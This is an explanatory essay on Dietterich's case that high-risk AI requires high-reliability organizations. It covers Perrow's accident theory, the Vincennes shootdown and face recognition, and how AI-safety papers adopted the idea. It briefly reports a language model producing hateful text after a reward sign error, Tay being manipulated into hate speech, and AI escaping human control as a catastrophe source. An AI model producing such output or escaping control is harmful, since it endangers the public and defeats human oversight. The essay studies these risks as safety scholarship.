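# Thomas Dietterich's case that high-risk AI needs high-reliability organizations

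## Background: are accidents in complex technology inevitable?

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, is a pioneer of machine learning and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His three-page note *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) argues that people should use AI in high-risk settings only inside high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. The term comes from the social science of accidents, and from a dispute that was already more than thirty years old when Dietterich took it up. One side held that some technologies will produce accidents however hard their operators try. The other studied operators with good safety records to learn how they achieved them.

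### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the pessimistic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He later summarized it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. Few engineers would dispute his premise that people build nothing perfectly. Faults can arise in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers know this and add backups, buffers and alarms, which usually work. But occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered. The combination gets past safeguards that engineers built against the failures they could imagine, and the operators have to guess what is happening.

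Perrow calls the property that makes such surprises possible interactive complexity. A chemical plant has it because waste heat from one stage is used to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up somewhere else. An assembly line mostly lacks it, because a breakdown in the middle will not combine in strange ways with a breakdown near the end. Adding safeguards does not reliably help, since each one adds another part with its own connections. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown.

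Complexity alone causes puzzling failures, but people can often sort them out if they have time. Under the second condition, tight coupling, one failure spreads to other parts before people can intervene, because the steps run in a fixed order, nothing can wait, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Perrow's examples show that a system can have one property without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can take back a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails the damage spreads at once, but the cause is clear. Perrow's conclusion applies only to systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants. In these systems, he concluded, a combination of failures will eventually arise that nobody understands quickly enough to stop. He called the result a normal accident because the system's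 own structure makes it inevitable, though he expected such accidents to be rare.

The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the high-pressure injection of water into the reactor, as they had been trained to do. The designers had not considered that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading. More than half the core melted, and Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest. The plant narrowly avoided a large release of radioactivity.

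Perrow also concluded from such cases that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for central control, because responses must be fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. But only the people close to the machinery can make sense of an odd interaction between small faults, so complexity calls for decentralized control. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to organize for both at the same time. He therefore recommended that technologies that could kill hundreds of people in a single accident be redesigned, sharply reduced in scale or abandoned.

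The theory covers fewer disasters than its title suggests. Perrow separated normal accidents from the far more common kind in which a component fails and somebody could have prevented it, and he put Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in the preventable group. But *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), an early study from the opposing camp, listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting his criteria for normal accidents. If specialists cannot agree on which accidents are normal, it is hard to count them or to test a theory about how often they should occur.

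Dietterich summarizes Perrow even more loosely, as claiming that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with sufficiently many feedback loops. Perrow treats feedback loops as one of eight marks of complexity, and the summary leaves out tight coupling, the other half of his theory. Read literally, it would make catastrophic accidents unavoidable even in complex but loosely coupled organizations such as universities. It also obscures a remedy, because if tight coupling is half the problem, then slowing a system down or building slack into it helps even when nobody can make the system simpler. Finally, the summary equates accidents with catastrophes, which Perrow was careful not to do. He noted a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the potential of the one at Bhopal, none of which met the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly,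 such as a dense population nearby with no warning.

### Organizations with good records

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began their project at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and the organizational psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the work, Roberts writes that they reversed the usual method by studying organizations that seemed likely to fail but had not. She names the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. (The 1987 article gives the third as the management of the electricity grid by Pacific Gas & Electric, the utility that also ran Diablo Canyon.) The team relied on long observation because they did not yet know what to ask in a questionnaire.

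The carriers were the hardest case, because a crew launches and lands jets on a short, moving deck, with fuel and live bombs close by, and nearly the whole crew turns over about every forty months. Yet their record was very good. To stop a landing aircraft, sailors must set each of four arresting-gear engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a setting error. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

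Rochlin and colleagues also found that a carrier is a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations the crew works as if the ranks were nearly flat, because events on deck move too fast for anyone to consult a chain of command. Roberts describes a general pattern in which decisions follow rank in routine periods and pass to whoever has the expertise in emergencies or at high tempo. The carriers were thus centralized and decentralized at different times, whereas Perrow had doubted that an organization could be both at once.

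All of this was expensive. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation period to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

Such findings refute Perrow less than they first appear to. He claimed that accidents must happen eventually, and no finite run of safe years can contradict that. The Berkeley group's claim was about accident rates, so a single accident would not contradict it either. Dietterich's slides for a talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, present a stronger version of the HRO view, that organizational design, culture and management can prevent accidents. The evidence from the carriers supports a weaker claim, that some organizations have far fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. Even that claim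 rests on a sample that the researchers chose for its success, as Roberts concedes.

### The five practices

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld drew five habits of mind and organization from the case studies and called them collective mindfulness. Dietterich took his list from their paper. The Field Guide's summary of the paper, *Organizing for High Reliability*, describes it as shifting attention from the structure of reliable organizations to what people in them do from moment to moment.

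The first practice is preoccupation with failure. People in an HRO assume that their system can fail in ways they have not yet seen. They study every known failure and every near miss, an event that would have caused harm had circumstances been slightly different. They treat a quiet period as a sign that they may have stopped looking hard enough. All this depends on people reporting their own mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a sailor reported losing a tool that a jet engine could have sucked in. All the aircraft were grounded as a result, and the sailor received a commendation for the report.

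Reluctance to simplify interpretations means keeping several explanations of an event under consideration, and employing people different enough to produce them. High-reliability organizations rotate jobs, hire people with unusual training and hold frequent adversarial reviews. Constant turnover on Navy carriers also brings in different views, though it looks like a weakness. Young officers arrive with new ideas, long-serving petty officers argue for tradition and experience, and together they repeatedly re-examine even standard procedures.

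Sensitivity to operations means maintaining situational awareness, an accurate and current understanding of what the system and its surroundings are doing. Dietterich describes a small group that constantly asks whether known inputs explain the system's behavior or whether something else is at work. During a carrier landing, as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as crew members call out the arresting-gear settings. The talk sounds like noise to an outsider, but the experienced listeners are waiting for any departure from the routine and react to it almost at once.

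Even careful monitoring will miss some surprises, and commitment to resilience means preparing for them. Teams practice improvising by recombining familiar procedures in new ways and forming temporary groups to handle a problem, then disbanding them once it has passed. An aircraft carrier's crew can do this partly because most officers and many senior enlisted sailors know several other jobs and could take them over in an emergency.

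Weick and his co-authors called the last practice "underspecification of structures", which Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed "deference to expertise". Authority goes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, and anyone may raise an alarm. On a flight deck, even the most junior sailor has the authority and the duty to suspend operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right.

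Weick and his colleagues offered these practices as a direct reply to Perrow. They accepted that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but denied that they make accidents inevitable. They argued that people understand more of a complex system if they keep considering several interpretations, and that giving people the freedom to stop the system loosens its coupling.

### The *Vincennes*

Dietterich explains in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) that he came to this research through Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018). He was struck by its discussion of Aegis, the computer system that links a warship's radar to its weapons and can, in one setting, fire without further human approval.

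On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, was in a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. Two aircraft took off in quick succession from a nearby airport used for both civilian and military flights. According to Scharre, one was an Iranian F-14 fighter and the other was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner whose normal route took it towards the ship. The crew confused the two. After several radio warnings went unanswered, the captain ordered the crew to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

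The Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives two possible explanations. First, the display had no indicator for the rate of change of altitude, so operators had to compare readings taken at different moments and do the arithmetic themselves, in combat. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had fought for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. Second, Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard about a plane that really was descending.

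Each school can cite the case as support. The crew made a four-minute decision using a highly automated system, and there was a freak mix-up of numbers, which seems to fit Perrow's theory. But by one press account, the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen, which suggests a failure of the organization. Ding sees some truth in both readings but puts more weight on how the Navy bought the software, because by the time crews could train on Aegis, it was too late to correct its design. If he is right, good practice on board would have had only a limited effect.

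The *Vincennes* shootdown is an odd basis for a warning about autonomous machines. According to Dietterich's slides, the crew armed Aegis, which then shot the airliner down. In Scharre's account, a person decided to fire, human error was the cause, and more automation might have helped, since a system with well-written firing rules should not have engaged an aircraft that was on a commercial route and broadcasting an identification signal. The case does show that a crew and a machine can have the correct information between them and still act on a mistaken view of the situation.

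Scharre reports that the Navy afterwards ran its Aegis ships on HRO principles, borrowing from its carriers and its submarine safety program. (The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, when the program began. As of 2003, it had never lost a submarine certified under the program.) Only the captain may activate the rules under which Aegis fires, or delegate that power in writing. When a ship arrives in a new region, its crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger them. In the training session Scharre watched, a sailor kept a hand on the key that cuts power to the weapons, even in the fully automatic setting, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched.

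No similar accident occurred in the nearly thirty years between the *Vincennes* shootdown and Scharre's book, which is encouraging but thin evidence. Aegis had been in service for only five years when the accident happened, and crews rarely fight gun battles beneath civilian air routes. Scharre limited the claim to peacetime. He doubted that fully autonomous weapons could match the record in war, where crews cannot build up everyday experience, an enemy is trying to make the system fail, and the people who make an organization reliable are absent when the weapon acts. He wrote that safety there would take "something more than high-reliability organizations", namely machines that are themselves highly reliable, for which he saw no precedent. Dietterich's note credits Scharre with the view that an organization must be highly reliable to use autonomous weapons safely, but does not mention his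 doubt that this would be enough.

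## Dietterich's argument: from robust software to robust organizations

Dietterich first surveyed ways to make AI itself more dependable in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) the year before Scharre's book appeared. He never mentions high-reliability organizations in the address, but he does explain why he expected software to keep failing in ways its designers had not foreseen.

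### Acting on an incomplete model

The address concerns uses of AI in which a mistake could kill people or do great financial damage, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, power grids and autonomous weapons. These systems act on a model of the world, and Dietterich argued that no such model can be complete. For example, a car will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tailpipe, and nobody can list every such condition. Nor can anyone list all the consequences of an action. Even if people could build a complete model, they could not train it. As a rough rule, a learning system's error rate rises with the complexity of its model and falls with the amount of training data, so a complete model would need an enormous amount of data.

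He therefore divided the problem into known unknowns, which are uncertain aspects of the world that a model represents explicitly, such as the chance of rain, and unknown unknowns, which are aspects the model leaves out. His four technical ideas for handling known unknowns were to optimize against an imaginary adversary, penalize needlessly complex models, avoid bad outcomes as well as seek good ones, and draw conclusions that hold up when the probabilities are slightly wrong. His four for unknown unknowns were to detect when a model has failed, model causes instead of correlations, combine several methods, and add knowledge to the model.

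Dietterich also named five things that a high-stakes system must withstand, the first being errors by its human operators. The other four were badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model, and gaps in its model. He observed that in surgery and weapons the person and the machine act as one agent, then set human operators aside to concentrate on errors and gaps in models.

One of his eight ideas is to have planning software maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Most planning software maximizes the average over all outcomes, so a conservation plan can score well even if the species dies out a quarter of the time. In Dietterich's illustration, the worst 10 percent of outcomes averaged 3.06 under an ordinary plan and 3.94 under the plan that maximized CVaR, but the CVaR plan had a much smaller chance of a very good result.

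This caution also protects against errors in the model. Suppose an adversary can multiply the model's probability for any course of events by up to 10, provided that the total still comes to one. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probability of the worst tenth of outcomes by 10, which raises their total probability to one and leaves none for the others. The average result in the altered model is then the average of the worst tenth, so the plan that does best against this adversary is the one with the highest CVaR. In general, planning for the worst fraction α means guarding against an adversary who can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. Chow and colleagues proved in 2015 that the equivalence also holds for sequences of decisions, where the adversary can distort the probabilities at every step but the product of the distortions cannot exceed 1/α.

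However, if a model gives an event zero probability, the adversary cannot introduce it, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero. The cautious plan therefore does not protect against that event. To protect against it, a system has to detect that its model has failed.

Dietterich's group at Oregon State University learned how hard this is when it trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories. The system did well on test images from those categories. But a net dragged through a stream also collects leaves, twigs and other kinds of bugs, and the system had learned to assign every image to one of the 54 categories, so it would always label a twig as an insect. The researchers tried having it abstain when its confidence was low. With the confidence threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20 percent of the familiar insects and accepted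 more than 20 percent of the unfamiliar objects.

A separate anomaly detector worked better. An anomaly is an observation that is very unlikely under a system's model of normal operation, and the detector rejects anything too unlikely before it reaches the classifier. The group trained a detector on the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the other letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

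By the time of a later talk, *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2021), his group could guarantee a limit on the share of novel items missed. The method needs a second, unlabeled sample that contains some novel items, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of novelty in that sample. When novel items are rare, halving their share roughly quadruples the data needed. This is a problem for accident prevention because the most worrying failures are often the rarest.

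Someone also has to deal with whatever the system rejects. In a stream survey, an expert can look at the doubtful specimens the next day, but a car in traffic needs a decision immediately. Dietterich came close to this point when he discussed weapons in his address. He opposed putting autonomous weapons on the battlefield without strong guarantees for the "combined human-robot system", and thought a treaty banning them would be safer.

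### The argument of the note

The note on robust organizations, which appeared online in December 2018 and in a journal issue the next month, takes up the human side. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human organization deploys every AI system.
2. The more powerful a technology is, the more it magnifies the mistakes of the people who design and use it. An angry man with a machine gun can kill hundreds, while the same man with his fists cannot.
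3. In high-risk settings, magnified mistakes can be catastrophic.
4. Some organizations run hazardous technology with very few accidents, and researchers have identified five practices that they share.
5. So people should use AI in high-risk settings only where they and the AI together form a high-reliability organization.

Dietterich's abstract limits the conclusion to high-risk applications, but the last sentence of the note applies it to AI in general. The broader version would stop an ordinary office from running a spam filter. The narrower version is the fairer reading, because Dietterich had already said in his 2017 address that voice assistants and recommendation engines are low-stakes uses whose errors are easy to manage.

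Dietterich concluded that human-AI teams should be built to carry out the five practices, that AI should be kept out of settings where the organization cannot be highly reliable, and that AI should monitor the team and stop the work if necessary.

### Turning the practices into software

For the first of these, Dietterich proposed techniques for each practice. In an August 2019 talk at the third DECISION-AI workshop in Canberra, he also graded the state of the art on four tasks: situational awareness, detecting anomalies and near misses, explaining them, and improvising solutions. The table matches each task to the practice it most resembles.

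| Practice | What the AI system should do | AI alone | Human-AI team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Watch itself, the team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses | B | C |
| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | Use varied models to produce several explanations | D | D |
| Sensitivity to operations | Track what is happening and share that picture with the team | A | C |
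| Commitment to resilience | Replan as events unfold, together with people, and limit the downside | F | D |
| Deference to expertise | Know what it and each team member are good at, and pass problems to the right one | No grade | No grade |

Dietterich gave situational awareness an A because engineers have mature methods for it. The system keeps a probability for each state the world might be in. When a sensor reading arrives, the system raises the probability of states in which that reading was likely and lowers the others, then predicts what its next action will lead to. These predictions also help it detect anomalies. Dietterich scored surprise as −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the system had given to what it then observed. An expected reading scores close to zero, and less likely readings score higher.

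Near misses are harder to detect because the readings may look normal throughout. Dietterich proposed changing an earlier state or action slightly and working out what would have followed. If the result is much worse than what really happened, the event counts as a near miss. The system needs a causal model to do this, and he thought researchers had neglected the problem.

His example of explaining an anomaly came from a network of more than 500 automatic weather stations in Africa. If the combination of temperature and humidity looks wrong but the temperature record looks normal by itself, the humidity sensor is probably broken. This reasoning works when someone has listed the possible faults in advance, but the cause of a real surprise may not be on the list.

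The note also recommends combining diverse models, so that an error in one is less likely to be critical. Dietterich's 2017 address supports this with the example of SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems. SATzilla solved 92 percent of a benchmark within the time limit, compared with 80 percent for the best single solver. But Dietterich also cautions that a collection of learned models, unlike a logic solver, has no way to check that it has found a solution.

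Dietterich's example for improvisation was planning tools from space missions, in which a person moves an activity and the software rearranges the rest of the schedule. Improvisation was the only task on which adding people raised the grade. Adding them lowered the grade for situational awareness, and he blamed poor interfaces and poor communication. One of his examples was the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York. By his account, the autopilot had been compensating for ice on the aircraft without the pilots' knowledge, and when it could no longer compensate, it handed control to a crew who did not understand the situation.

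The grades are one expert's judgment of the methods of the time, though he showed them again, unchanged, in his 2021 talk.

### Face recognition at events and on body cameras

Dietterich's second lesson rules out some uses of AI entirely, and he applied it to police face recognition. South Wales Police had used the technology at 15 public events, where it produced 234 correct matches with people wanted on warrants and 2,451 false ones, so 91.3 percent of the alerts were wrong.

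He called this the false alarm rate, which is easy to misread as the share of innocent passers-by whom the software flagged. That share could have been tiny, but the note does not give the number of faces scanned. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The false alarm rate in his sense was therefore 100 percent, although the software had flagged only about 0.0003 percent of the people scanned.

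He also wrote that the police "caught" the 234 people. But as Peskett (2025) reported in *Has using facial recognition to combat crime in south Wales been good...*, the force had made only 93 arrests with the technology by August 2025, after more than 150 deployments, so most of the 234 matches cannot have ended in an arrest.

Dietterich was concerned with how police respond to an alert, not with the fact that nine alerts in ten were wrong. Police who want to catch every wanted person have to set the software to report weak matches, which produces false alarms. At an event, staff can check every alert, look for patterns in the mistakes, and keep the list of wanted people and their photographs accurate. An officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed can do none of this. In Perrow's terms, the checks at an event make the coupling between a software error and a police action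 looser than it is in a confrontation.

False alerts have since become rare. By August 2025, South Wales Police had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without one, according to Nation.Cymru. In London, the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 2,372 alerts from January to August. The force confirmed 13 of them, or about 0.5 percent, as false. The log does not count wanted people whom the cameras missed, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the improvement comes from better software and how much from ignoring weak matches.

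The few remaining errors may affect some groups more than others. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, though the force said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant. In the AIhub version of his argument, Dietterich had asked for fallback methods to compensate for the software's weakness on dark skin.

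Better software also changes what the organization has to guard against. Officers will learn to check alerts if nine in ten are wrong, but they may stop checking if only one in 180 is, which is why HROs distrust quiet periods. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest, when they should have investigated them as leads. The case supports Dietterich's emphasis on the organization, but it also shows that keeping the technology out of gunfights is not enough.

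His objection to body cameras remains largely untested. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a month-long trial of face-recognition cameras on up to 50 officers (Biometric Update, *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*). But the software reported nothing to the wearer, so no officer had to handle an alert during a confrontation (Malwarebytes, *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams*, 2025).

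South Wales Police have given frontline officers a face-recognition phone app, which they can use on someone who refuses to give a name. It led to ten arrests in its first few months, according to Swansea Bay News' *South Wales and Gwent police roll out facial recognition app*. An officer using the app may be alone, as with a body camera, but can often choose a calm moment to use it. If the app proves safe, it will probably be more because officers have time to check than because of how many people are on hand. However, an inspector quoted in the article praised the app's value in "fast-moving situations", the kind that worried Dietterich.

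### Who can stop the work, and who is in charge

Dietterich's third lesson is that the AI system should monitor the people. He hoped it would one day detect overconfidence, inattention, complacency and even hubris in a team, and he wanted it to have the power to halt operations, as any human member of an HRO does.

The comparison with a flight deck only partly supports his case. A sailor who stops a landing by mistake delays the ship only a little, because the aircraft can go around again. Elsewhere, stopping can be dangerous, as when an autopilot disengages mid-flight. His slides address this by having the system switch to a safe backup plan, but somebody must have prepared one. False alarms are also a problem, because a complacency detector as crude as the letter detector would interrupt teams that were working well so often that they would look for ways to turn it off.

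In a 2019 interview for *AI Profiles*, Marion Neumann asked Dietterich whether the human or the AI should be in charge. He doubted that this was the right question. He said the aim is a team that is reliable as a whole, and every member shares responsibility for that. The AI system should work out which member, itself included, has the most expertise for a given decision. The team leader may delegate an action to the AI but remains morally responsible for it.

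This follows HRO practice in letting authority move to the expert, but it separates authority from blame more sharply than a ship's crew does. A captain who defers to a petty officer can question that person and judge the answer, whereas a leader who defers to an AI system because of its greater expertise may have no good way to check its decision and would still be responsible for the result. Dietterich's condition that people must be able to understand and predict the system is meant to prevent this, but the grade of C he gave for shared situational awareness suggests that teams did not yet fully meet it.

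### Necessary, or also sufficient?

On one of his slides, Dietterich ruled out any use of AI unless people can ensure that the organization around it is "highly reliable". If "highly reliable" means having very few accidents, the claim is true almost by definition and gives little guidance about a new system with no record. If it means following the five practices, the claim is substantial, but research on organizations chosen for their success cannot establish it. To show that the practices are necessary, someone would also have to look for organizations that run equally hazardous technology safely without them. There may be other routes to safety, such as redesigning a task so that a mistake does little harm, which is closer to what Perrow recommended.

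Dietterich gave human-AI teams no grade above a C on any of the four tasks, so under the substantial version of his standard, hardly any high-risk use of AI would have been acceptable in 2019. He doesn't draw that conclusion in either the note or the slides.

In the note, Dietterich argues that organizations must achieve high reliability to avoid catastrophe, but not that high reliability is sufficient. He leaves open whether good practice can make up for a poor machine. His 2017 address gives reasons to doubt that it can, since people can respond only to problems that they or the system notice in time. A police force could check every alert perfectly and still miss the wanted people its cameras failed to recognize.

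## How machine-learning researchers took up the argument

Between 2020 and 2023, three long papers on AI safety cited Dietterich's note. Each applied it to a different kind of organization, and all three dealt with catastrophes much larger than his examples. Other researchers found the same accident research independently of his note.

### Governing powerful AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 lines of research might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They cited Dietterich's note when discussing whether companies, governments and other groups should govern powerful AI jointly. Joint governance pools knowledge and makes it harder for one group to take a risk that the others would refuse. But it can tie institutions together so that a failure in one spreads to the rest, and encourage groupthink. Critch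 and Krueger had no theory of when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so they suggested studying how people have overseen dangerous technology in the past.

They turned to Perrow for failures and to HROs for successes, remarking that Dietterich had already "argued somewhat" for learning from such organizations. Their short account of Perrow is more exact than Dietterich's, since it includes tight coupling and distinguishes normal accidents from failures of management. They did not recommend any particular HRO practice and only hoped that researchers might one day state the theories of high reliability mathematically, as principles for groups of people who delegate tasks to AI systems.

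One of their proposals would give every member of a diverse governing committee the power to begin shutting down an AI system, much as a sailor on a flight deck can stop a landing. But the sailor works for the same navy as everyone else on deck and has trained with them. Committee members from rival companies or states might suspect each other of stopping a system to gain an advantage.

### From anomaly detectors to AI companies

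Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, used the note to argue for better anomaly detectors. They cited its point that HROs are fairly good at avoiding catastrophes, and suggested that such organizations may operate future machine-learning systems. The operators would need detectors that catch most anomalies but raise few false alarms, since people stop responding when there are too many. They would also need possible explanations for each anomaly, and help in telling a nuisance from a real hazard. Dietterich had called for much the same research, and he gave feedback on the paper. In 2021, detectors for large images still could not reliably recognize previously unseen random noise as unusual.

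Dietterich made high reliability a condition for using AI in dangerous settings, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues only predicted that high-reliability organizations may one day run it. Their version gives engineers something to build but would not stop anyone from deploying an AI system. They also strengthened his case by arguing that even dependable technology is dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make poor decisions. Nuclear weapons were dependable during the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turmoil still led to several close calls.

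*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains how to assess risks to humanity's survival. It cites an earlier paper on anomaly detection that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote with Dietterich, but not his note on high-reliability organizations. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw instead on Perrow, Todd La Porte and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They distinguish the risk that an AI system fails from the risk that an organization operates the system badly, for example because competition pushes the organization to neglect safety or because its staff have grown used to alarms.

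In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) counted weak organizations as one of four sources of AI catastrophe, along with malicious use, competitive races and AI systems that escape human control. They cite Dietterich's note for the claim that some organizations avoid catastrophes while running reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their main paragraph on HROs cites only a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini, although it follows the note closely in places. In both texts, for example, HROs encourage people to report "all mistakes and anomalies".

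The main change was that Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether a company could build AI safely, whereas Dietterich had asked whether a police force or a navy could use it safely. They describe a mistake at OpenAI that even a careful customer could not have prevented. Researchers who were tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. Overnight, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it.

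They recommended that companies show that a system is safe before training or releasing it, release it in stages, hire outsiders to look for flaws, and prepare response plans, which they note are common in HROs. They also wanted a chief risk officer to review important decisions and an internal audit team to report directly to the board. These measures give the power to object to people near the top of the company, whereas on a flight deck even the most junior sailor has it. The overview includes a story about a fictional risk officer who can advise the company but cannot stop its work. The officer warns against training a new model, gives in when outnumbered, and resigns after a second warning fails.

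The overview also warns that HRO practices are "not a panacea" and that AI companies will have to go beyond them. Engineers understand nuclear reactors far better than they understand AI, and reactors still have accidents. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than nearly all people, but researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently.

### Other routes to the same research

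Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, took the idea of HROs from Weick and his colleagues and do not cite Dietterich. To combine HRO theory with Perrow's, they borrowed an account from the management researcher Samir Shrivastava and colleagues. In this account, an organization's habits slowly drift from its written procedures, because shortcuts save time and nothing goes wrong. The parts of the system come to depend on each other less. Then an emergency or a special mission suddenly makes them depend on each other again, and people no longer used to working that way cannot keep up. HRO theory describes the organization until its good practices decay, after which Perrow's theory describes what can happen.

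If this is right, an organization can lose high reliability without noticing. That supports Dietterich's third lesson, that AI should monitor the organization for complacency and similar threats. It also means an organization that was fit to use AI when it deployed a system may not be fit a few years later.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a rating scheme for AI systems. They had found some malicious intent in only eight of 92 incidents from a public database, so accidents were the larger problem. The user of the scheme rates how tightly the AI is coupled to other parts of a system, how complex their interactions are, how quickly its outputs take effect, and how easily people can see and correct a mistake. Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting hate speech, scored badly on nearly every measure. Williams and Yampolskiy concluded that a person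 should have checked each post before it went out.

Another of their cases shows how hard it is to foresee accidents, even with a simple machine. The scheme includes an estimate of the worst damage someone could do by taking over the AI, which they put at about 200 dollars for a robot vacuum cleaner. In a footnote, they report that a similar robot had caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person.

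Their final rules include keeping a non-AI backup system, setting up an ethics committee when outsiders could suffer serious harm, and adding central control around risky AI components. None of the rules requires reviews of near misses or lets frontline staff stop the work. The call for central control also fits poorly with their own account of HROs, which keep shared goals and culture central but leave decisions to the people on the spot.

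The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recommended several of the same habits in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), without mentioning HROs or citing Dietterich. He called for leaders who are committed to safety, staff who feel invited to report problems, internal reviews of failures and near misses, and public reports when things go wrong. He also wanted outsiders such as regulators, auditors and insurers to check the organization's work, a step Dietterich's note does not discuss. His warning about the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, describes the opposite of preoccupation with failure. By his account, its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots had no training in how to override it.

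Dietterich treats an AI system as a member of the team, while Shneiderman writes that computers are not teammates and should support people who remain in control. Yet Shneiderman approves of machines that overrule people in narrow cases, such as a car that will not start if the driver fails a breath test, or a jet whose reverse thrust will not engage until a sensor detects that the plane is on the ground. Each device checks one measurable condition, but Dietterich hoped that AI would stop a team for overconfidence or hubris, which are much harder to measure and easier to dispute.

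### How much can an organization make up for?

These proposals help only if people can catch or contain the machine's mistakes. In 2025 the US National Academies published a study of machine learning in safety-critical systems. The committee, which included Dietterich, pointed to the gap between machine-learning systems that are right 95 to 97 percent of the time and safety-critical engineering, which may require error rates near one in a billion.

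Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed a measure from the mathematician Terence Tao that shows the size of this gap. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines" of reliability, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. An accuracy of 95 to 97 percent is about 1.3 to 1.5 nines, and an error rate of one in a billion is nine. If people had to close the gap entirely by checking, they could miss only one machine error in every 30 to 50 million.

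No organization in the HRO studies has demonstrated an error rate as low as one in a billion. Even the *Enterprise*'s million or so arresting-gear settings are far too few to establish one. The comparison is rough, because engineers often count failures per hour of operation, while machine-learning researchers count wrong answers, many of which do no harm. Still, it suggests that good organizational practice cannot make a system with ordinary machine-learning accuracy safe enough for a job where every error is dangerous. Someone would have to improve the system or change the job so that most errors do little damage.

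Hendrycks and Mazeika add that some number of nines of reliability is enough for most risks, but not for extinction, which cannot be tolerated even once. An aircraft carrier with very few accidents is a success, but the same standard would be too low for an AI company if one of its accidents could end human life.

### Teams of AI agents

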